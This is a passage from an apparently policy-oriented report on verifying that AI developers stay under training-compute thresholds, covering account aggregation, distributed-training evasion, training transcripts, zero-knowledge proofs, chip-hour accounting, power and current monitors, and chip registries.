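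A more basic limitation is that the method starts from a known customer. If the three accounts in the example have different identifiers, the provider runs steps 4 to 7 separately for each and never adds the accounts together. Seferis and Fist rely on providers to verify identities, and point out that providers already record billing addresses, payment cards, internet addresses and device identifiers. A registry could search these records for overlaps. It could also check every pair of large accounts for unusual exchanges of data, whoever owned them. If 200 accounts were above the screening limit, there would be 19,900 pairs, which a computer could easily handle.

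Jobs below all three limits are not counted in any total. A developer would need more than a hundred such jobs to reach 10^26 operations, and each would have to run without the fast connections that normally make training efficient. That would be slow and expensive, but whether it is impractical depends on how much data the parts of a training run have to exchange.

### Training with little communication

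Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if developers can train a model in parts that exchange almost no data. When they wrote, researchers had reduced communication about 500-fold for small models, using four sites with eight GPUs each. They thought their method would still work for large models, because the remaining traffic would be heavy and regular, and nobody had shown such a reduction at frontier scale. They also argued that any large exchange is suspicious, because a training job normally has no reason to send data outside its cluster. This seems too strong, since developers also load training data from elsewhere and back up their checkpoints.

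More recent work weakens their case. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation based on published experiments and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every current compute threshold with chips spread over many small, poorly connected sites. Rahman also rated possible countermeasures by how well they would work against governments and against companies and other non-state developers.

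| Countermeasure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Recommended by Rahman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |
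| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | No, because of the extreme burden on others |

The low rating for traffic monitoring is relevant to step 6 of Seferis and Fist's method, but the two proposals involve monitoring traffic from different places. Rahman considers internet companies searching millions of connections for unidentified sites. A cloud provider already knows which customer has which chips, and can see how many operations the chips perform even if they exchange little data. For rented chips, a verifier could therefore drop the data test and add up all of an owner's simultaneous jobs. This would catch more split runs, but also many groups of unrelated jobs.

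The memory proposal came out of a draft international agreement by MIRI, where Rahman works. The draft required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a revision that also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Sites with less memory have to train smaller models or divide a model between them, and both are inefficient. MIRI wrote in April that the change would nearly double the cost of evasion. Rahman's later paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 operations, and both sources estimate that evasion would require about five times as many sites.

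More sites mean more staff to install and repair equipment, and any of them could report the scheme. Rahman models whistleblower rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill to do the same for illegal chip exports. Investigators could also examine the financial records of large chip purchases, much as they look for structured bank deposits.

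Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. In a scheme with many sites, evidence from one inspection could lead to the other sites.

These measures help a verifier find the chips and their owners, but they don't add up operations. Once it has found them, the verifier can apply the totals described above. For chips in hidden sites, the lack of any record is a bigger problem than joining records.

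### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

The evidence so far links accounts to each other. A verifier could also try to link each account directly to a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the firmware in AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (parameters) held in the chip's memory. In a large run, each snapshot would cover only the part of the model held on that chip.

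The developer keeps a training transcript containing the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which is enough to repeat the training. An inspector examines a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for every snapshot on them. The two sides then check, with high probability, that following the transcript would have produced each snapshot. The developer hands over hashes of the snapshots and transcripts, and the design is meant to keep the model and data confidential during the check.

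Suppose an inspector in the three-account example samples chips at South and finds snapshots that match the transcript of the model the developer trained at North. The match ties the accounts to one run, even if the leases are in different names. If the developer claims that South's chips trained a different model, it has to produce another transcript that leads to the same weights, which the checking procedure should make infeasible.

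Transcripts can also link runs that took place one after another. If a transcript starts from weights that are already trained, the verifier can ask for the transcript that produced them, and repeat this back to random starting values or a known public model. Adding up the operations along this chain gives the total per model needed to apply the threshold laws. This total would include the later reinforcement learning in the example, which looked like a separate job in the usage records.

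Shavit presents the proposal as a high-level design with several unsolved problems, including how to make sure that no other valid transcript could have produced a given snapshot. The snapshots also require new firmware that an operator can't replace unnoticed, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. A regulator could start with the transcripts, since developers already save checkpoints and settings for their own use. But without snapshots from the chips, the regulator would have nothing independent to check the transcripts against, and a developer could leave a run out.

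### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations while keeping the model secret. Shavit considered such methods too inefficient for large training runs. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that these methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

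Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design that would avoid most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to a model design, a dataset and a set of starting weights. It also publishes a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. Devices that the auditor controls hash the traffic between servers.
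3. The auditor picks steps and values at random. The developer repeats the chosen steps and produces a proof that the declared calculation leads to the published hashes.
4. Each proof includes a running count, which is the previous count plus the operations in the new step. No valid proof exists for a step that would take the count over the maximum.

The count comes from the declared model design, so it covers only the operations needed for training, not everything the chips execute. This would fit the Commission's rule on recomputation.

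A few random checks can expose a large understatement. Suppose a developer declares enough data for 9 × 10^25 operations but trains on a third more, bringing the true total to 1.2 × 10^26. A quarter of the steps then use undeclared data. A check of one random step has a one-in-four chance of catching such a step, so 17 checks have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. The auditor's network devices count the steps separately.

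Peigné-Lefebvre and his co-authors estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time they repeat a calculation, which they normally don't. The team measured that overhead at 1.6% to 8.2%, but on eight H100s and a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000. A set of checks on the compute total alone might cost $15,000 to $25,000.

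These figures are mostly projections for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training in the number formats that GPUs actually use. Nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 400,000 times larger than that. If this can't be done, they would have to redesign the protocol.

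The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models. Open problems include mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training at more than one site. The network devices in step 2 have to observe every connection between servers, which becomes difficult when different companies control parts of the network. In the three-account example, the proof would therefore not yet work for the period when North and South trained the model together.

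A run that moved from one provider to another would be easier to handle, because the second provider's chain of hashes could begin with the last weights from the first. But the verifier would have to require this link, because the running count begins at zero with whatever starting weights the developer commits to. If those weights had already taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train at North, a valid proof for the work at South would show only 4 × 10^25. The developer should therefore also have to prove where the starting weights came from, either by generating them from a public random number or by presenting the earlier chain.

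## Checking that no chips or hours are missing

A developer can hand over authentic, correctly labeled records that add up and still mislead the verifier by leaving some out. If a company has 100,000 H100s and submits signed records for 95,000 of them, every signature will be valid and nothing in the records will show that the other 5,000 chips exist.

A set of records is complete if it covers every chip that could have worked on the model and every hour in which it could have done so. Baker and colleagues say the verifier has to account for all use of the data centers it knows about and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. For known data centers, the verifier can start from a list of chips and look for missing hours. Hidden chips are harder to find because there is no list to start from.

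### The balance

Compute accounting compares the work that a known set of chips could have done with the work that the operator can show they did. In chip-hours, the balance is:

known chips × elapsed time = declared work + verified idle time + remainder

The remainder is the time that nobody has explained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the aim is to not leave enough compute for a violation, so the operator doesn't have to reduce the remainder to zero.

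Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. If the operator accounts for 95% of them, 10.8 million are missing. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the missing chip-hours are enough for about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and well below California's.

The verifier finds the largest acceptable remainder by dividing the threshold by the number of operations a chip can perform in an hour, and then by the total chip-hours. The result depends heavily on the assumed operations per hour.

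| Assumed rate | Remainder that reaches 10^25 | Remainder that reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 7.0 million chip-hours (3.3%) | 70 million (33%) |
| 16-bit peak | 2.8 million (1.3%) | 28 million (13%) |
| 8-bit peak | 1.4 million (0.65%) | 14 million (6.5%) |

The share of chip time that can go unaccounted for shrinks as the fleet grows. With a million H100s, the operator would have to account for all but 0.33% of chip time to rule out an unreported run at the EU threshold, even at 40% utilization.

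The share of hours a verifier can leave unexplained shrinks over time, because a developer could use the unexplained hours from several periods to train one model. If 5% of hours are unexplained in each of six successive 90-day periods, or about 18 months, they are enough for 9.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization, just short of California's threshold. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours across periods instead of starting again from zero each time.

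Unexplained work could also have gone into a model that the developer did declare. If the largest declared model used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, another 5 × 10^24 would bring it to California's threshold, and the acceptable remainder over 90 days would fall from 33% to 1.6%.

### Crediting the declared work

Once the verifier has a list of chips, it can calculate the left side of the balance by simple multiplication. The declared work is harder to check, because the verifier has to decide how many chip-hours a job really needed. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, and suggest three ways to make the comparison with sensors outside the chips.

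One approach is to assume that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently. The verifier confirms how many operations a job needed, for example by repeating parts of it, and credits the operator with the chip-hours an efficient run would have taken. The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needed 7.5 × 10^25 operations and took 70 million active chip-hours, because its model FLOP utilization was only 30%. A verifier that assumed 50% would credit 42 million. The other 28 million would be added to the remainder, although the developer had done nothing wrong.

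Assuming a lower utilization makes it easier for a dishonest developer to hide work. If the verifier assumed 30% and the developer reached 40%, the developer could use nearly 18 million of the credited chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization achievable in practice and helping operators reach it, possibly with payment.

The verifier can also estimate the operations executed from measurements such as power, and limit how much recomputation the operator may claim. If the verifier allowed no recomputation for this model, 2.5 × 10^25 of the 10^26 executed operations would be unexplained. Banning recomputation would remove the uncertainty about how much took place, but it would make training considerably less efficient.

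The verifier could instead check whether each chip's physical signature, such as its power use over time, matches the declared job. It would then not need to estimate operations and would credit the hours that match. But a compressed job might produce the same signature in fewer chip-hours, and Baker and colleagues recommend research on whether this is possible.

In 2025, the MIRI report rated compute accounting as moderately feasible, on a timescale of less than a year. That looks optimistic if the opponent is determined. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and measurements published in 2026 show that one of the main sources of evidence is weak.

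### Idle time

The idle share can be larger than the acceptable remainder. If the idle share were 7%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, the fleet above would have 15 million idle chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier took the company's word for that figure and the chips had actually been training at 40% utilization, they could have performed 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

The evidence that chips were idle should fit the reason they were idle. For racks that have not started work, the operator can show delivery and installation dates, and an inspector can seal the power connection. Repair records can support claims of downtime. Spare chips are the hardest to check because they have to be ready to replace a failed chip at any moment.

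Unannounced checks of supposedly idle chips would help. If 7% of the fleet is idle, about 7,000 chips should be unused at any time. To reach the EU threshold in 90 days, about 3,250 of them would have to be training. An inspector who chose ten of the 7,000 at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in use, if the operator had no time to stop the job. The memory challenge described earlier could also be used for this.

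Allocated chips also have unused capacity. If a chip runs at 10% of its peak rate while answering customers' questions, the declared work accounts for all of its hours but may not account for all the operations it could have performed in that time.

### Compute allocation disclosures

Two proposals from November 2026 would have AI companies publish this kind of account regularly. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) recommends that companies report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check these reports. The purpose is to make it possible to slow AI development, which Lifland calls pacing. The auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see is divided as claimed and that the company has no other compute.

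Dean and Larsen work out the details. The company keeps a database of every job, with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and user or owner. Other fields depend on the kind of work:

- Research jobs include the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job if there was one, and any further jobs it started.
- Answers to customers include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later trains on them. The log also keeps the text unless the customer's terms forbid storage.
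- Internal use of a model includes the model, the tokens and any research jobs that it launched.
- Monitoring includes the jobs that the monitor was watching.

The company then classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, and estimates its idle compute. In the example disclosure, 64% of the compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to customers.

A regulator would have to adapt this log before using it for compute thresholds. Dean and Larsen place reinforcement-learning rollouts under internal use, a category with no field for whether the output feeds into training. They mainly want to separate research that makes models more capable from other uses, whichever model the research serves. To apply a threshold, a regulator needs to know which model each rollout helped to train.

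A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. The published report includes the auditing method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from the category that supposedly adds no capability, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of that category's compute were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it, though someone would still have to recognize it as mislabeled.

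Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would strongly pressure companies to cheat. They list seven attacks and single out two, using compute outside the company and misclassifying research. Both can happen without deliberate deception, as staff gradually learn what makes the figures look good. Executives could also lie, or employees could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings, where false statements carry more liability.

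The 6% error mentioned earlier assumes more robust auditing than this. It is Larsen and Dean's own estimate, not the result of an audit, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. An error of that size would be tolerable for a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research, but it is rather large for compute thresholds. In the 100,000-chip example, it comes to 13 million chip-hours per period, or about 1.8 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization. Over six periods, it would add up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, more than California's threshold.

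### What hardware signatures would add

The disclosures depend on company logs and on the auditors who examine them. Avellar and Grunewald's plan also depends on both. It would have cloud providers report each customer's total operations twice a year, supported by billing and utilization records. An auditor can compare one company record with another, but if the logging software missed a job, the records may all agree and still omit it.

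A secure meter would give the auditor a total that did not come from the company. If the meters on the 100,000 chips recorded 1.95 × 10^26 operations and the company's log accounted for 1.80 × 10^26, the remaining 1.5 × 10^25 would need an explanation, regardless of the chip-hours. The auditor would not have to guess the utilization. The largest acceptable remainder would be the threshold minus the operations already used for the company's largest model.

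Signed running totals would also confirm which chips were idle, and device identities would stop an operator from listing one idle chip twice.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes signed receipts for each job. A developer could show that none of its receipts came from a run above the threshold and that the jobs they cover used the full capacity of its data centers. An operator that only runs scientific simulations could combine a month's receipts into one statement that its chips did no AI work. In both cases the guarantee processor would keep the details of the jobs confidential.

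But signatures would not prevent jobs from being misclassified, and the verifier could not use them to find a chip missing from the list. Until secure meters exist, the verifier also needs a check on the total that does not depend on the chips' own reports.

### Power meters

Metering electricity could reveal missing chips or hours, because every operation uses some. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with meters on the unit that powers each server. Tamper-evident packaging and cameras would protect the meters, and inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

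Counting operations this way is much harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 and found values from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy varied by a factor of two. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations.

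They calculated how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. Such work can use only the energy that the declared work might plausibly have used but did not, and only the machine time that the declared work left free. They expressed the result as a fraction of what the chip could do running at its peak rate in the declared number format for the whole period. This fraction can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format.

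The last column below applies these fractions to 100,000 H100s over 90 days, which could perform at most 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. This is only an illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s and don't extend the calculation to a whole facility.

| What the verifier has | Undeclared work it could miss | In the 100,000-chip example |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and a confirmed number format | At least 0.41 and at most 1.16 | 3.2 to 8.9 × 10^26 |
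| The above, plus a repeat of the declared work at a known clock speed | At most 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| The above, with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power | At most 0.059 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The 0.41 comes from a demonstration on a real chip, while the upper figures are worst-case bounds that may exceed what an operator could achieve. Only the last row would rule out a run at California's threshold, and none would rule out one at the EU threshold. The second row also requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which verifiers currently have no deployable way to observe independently. Without that knowledge, repeating the declared work leaves the bound near one.

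Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a site is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a facility's total power draw. Their detector follows this rhythm as it drifts and distinguishes a site dominated by training from one dominated by inference. They tested it on modeled power traces with smaller jobs in the background, not on recordings from a working data center. A detection would contradict an operator's claim to be doing only inference, but it would not tell the verifier how many operations to add to the balance.

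### Network taps

Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that this distinctive traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, while the traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent. A verifier therefore has to place its devices inside the data center.

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Much as in the zero-knowledge design described earlier, the operator could commit to its declared jobs in advance, and the tap could sign hashes of selected traffic. The verifier would then pick a server and a short period at random and have a trusted cluster repeat the declared work, instead of relying on a cryptographic proof. If the cluster's traffic doesn't match the signed hash, the server was doing something other than what the operator declared.

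If undeclared work filled 3.3% of the fleet's chip-hours, enough to reach the EU threshold, about 90 random checks would have a 95% chance of including some of it.

Baker and colleagues note that the strongest taps would need new hardware next to the chips. They say the central problem, showing from the traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed job, is still unsolved. Work done entirely within one server may also produce no traffic on the cable. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, Cankaya also aims for a system that operators could add to existing data centers without giving up private information. He asks specialists to find mistakes in the draft.

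### Supply current

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested whether a sensor on a chip's power cable can confirm that the chip did only what its operator declared. The sensor, a Rogowski coil, loops around the cable and picks up changes in current without touching the circuit. It took about 200,000 readings a second on one Nvidia H200 and produced 23.4 hours of recordings.

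Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work: a language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and an idle chip. The detector flagged any five-second window that looked different from these recordings, so it needed no examples of prohibited training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise.

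In a continuous test, the monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. It raised none while the model was generating text, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to show that false alarms are rare on a busy chip.

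If each chip gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, far too many to investigate. However, false alarms on idle chips were brief and took up at most about 0.1% of the time. If that held across the cluster, no more than about 100 chips would be giving false alarms at any moment, whereas a run that reached the EU threshold in 90 days would keep about 3,250 chips in alarm. A verifier could therefore ignore single alarms and look for large groups of chips that stay in alarm.

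The method depends on the reference recordings of permitted work. If they are incomplete, the failure is usually obvious. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor learns to accept it. The monitor can then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work, so it appears to the verifier to work perfectly. In one test, this happened when training made up only about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold.

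Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and then test the monitor on work it knows is training. This test exposed one silent failure, in which the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not have exposed the corrupted threshold, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training while missing a hidden run. The verifier also has to record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

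These tests used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, about 0.003% of the size of a 5-trillion-parameter model. A commercial operator would also have many more kinds of declared work to record. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and undeclared test programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously.

Within those limits, measurements of supply current could support two entries in the balance by confirming that chips declared idle were idle and that chips declared as serving customers were not training. The measurements cannot show how many operations the chips performed.

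### What a chip registry must contain

Every check so far starts from a list of chips. A registry that supports the balance would need at least the following for each one:

| Entry | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Serial number and public key | To match each signed record to one chip |
| Chip type and peak rates | To convert hours into a limit on operations |
| Owner, operator and ultimate parent company | To include the chip in the right company's total |
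| Site and installation date | To know where to inspect, and when to start counting hours |
| Periods out of service | To check claims of idle time |
| Meter reading at each sale or move, if the chip has a secure meter | To keep work from disappearing between two owners |
| Evidence of destruction | To stop an owner from writing off a chip that still works |

The registry's entries should come from more than one party. The chipmaker can report what it shipped, the buyer what it received, and the data center what it installed. The number of chips manufactured must then equal the total in use, in storage, in transit and destroyed. Chips that a company designs and keeps for its own use, as Google does with many of its TPUs, may never appear in a sales record, so the registry would need production figures from the factory. Owners of chips sold before the registry began would have to declare them.

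### If some chips are unregistered

About 3,250 unregistered H100s running at 40% utilization could reach the EU threshold in 90 days, and 32,500 could reach California's. In both cases, the accounts for the registered chips would still balance exactly.

Finding such a site from its electricity use is difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously. An electricity company would notice a load of that size but could not tell that the site was doing AI work. At that rate, 3,250 chips would draw only about 3 megawatts. A site that generated its own power might not appear in the electricity company's records. Power data would be more useful alongside satellite images, since together they could reveal an ordinary-looking building that uses an unusual amount of power.

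People who know about an undeclared site may provide better evidence of it than sensors. Baker and colleagues list construction and maintenance workers, suppliers, and finance and procurement employees among those who would know. If a company is subject to domestic law, a regulator could also compare the registry with invoices, customs records and the assets in the company's accounts. This check would be weaker against a state that wanted to hide chips, because the state would control most of those records.

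If the registry may be incomplete, the balance supports only the claim that the registered chips did not train a model above the threshold. To extend the claim to the whole company, the verifier needs a limit on how many unregistered chips the company could have used. For a 90-day period, that limit is about 650 H100s under the EU threshold and 6,500 under California's, assuming the chips run at their 8-bit peak rate and no other compute is unexplained.
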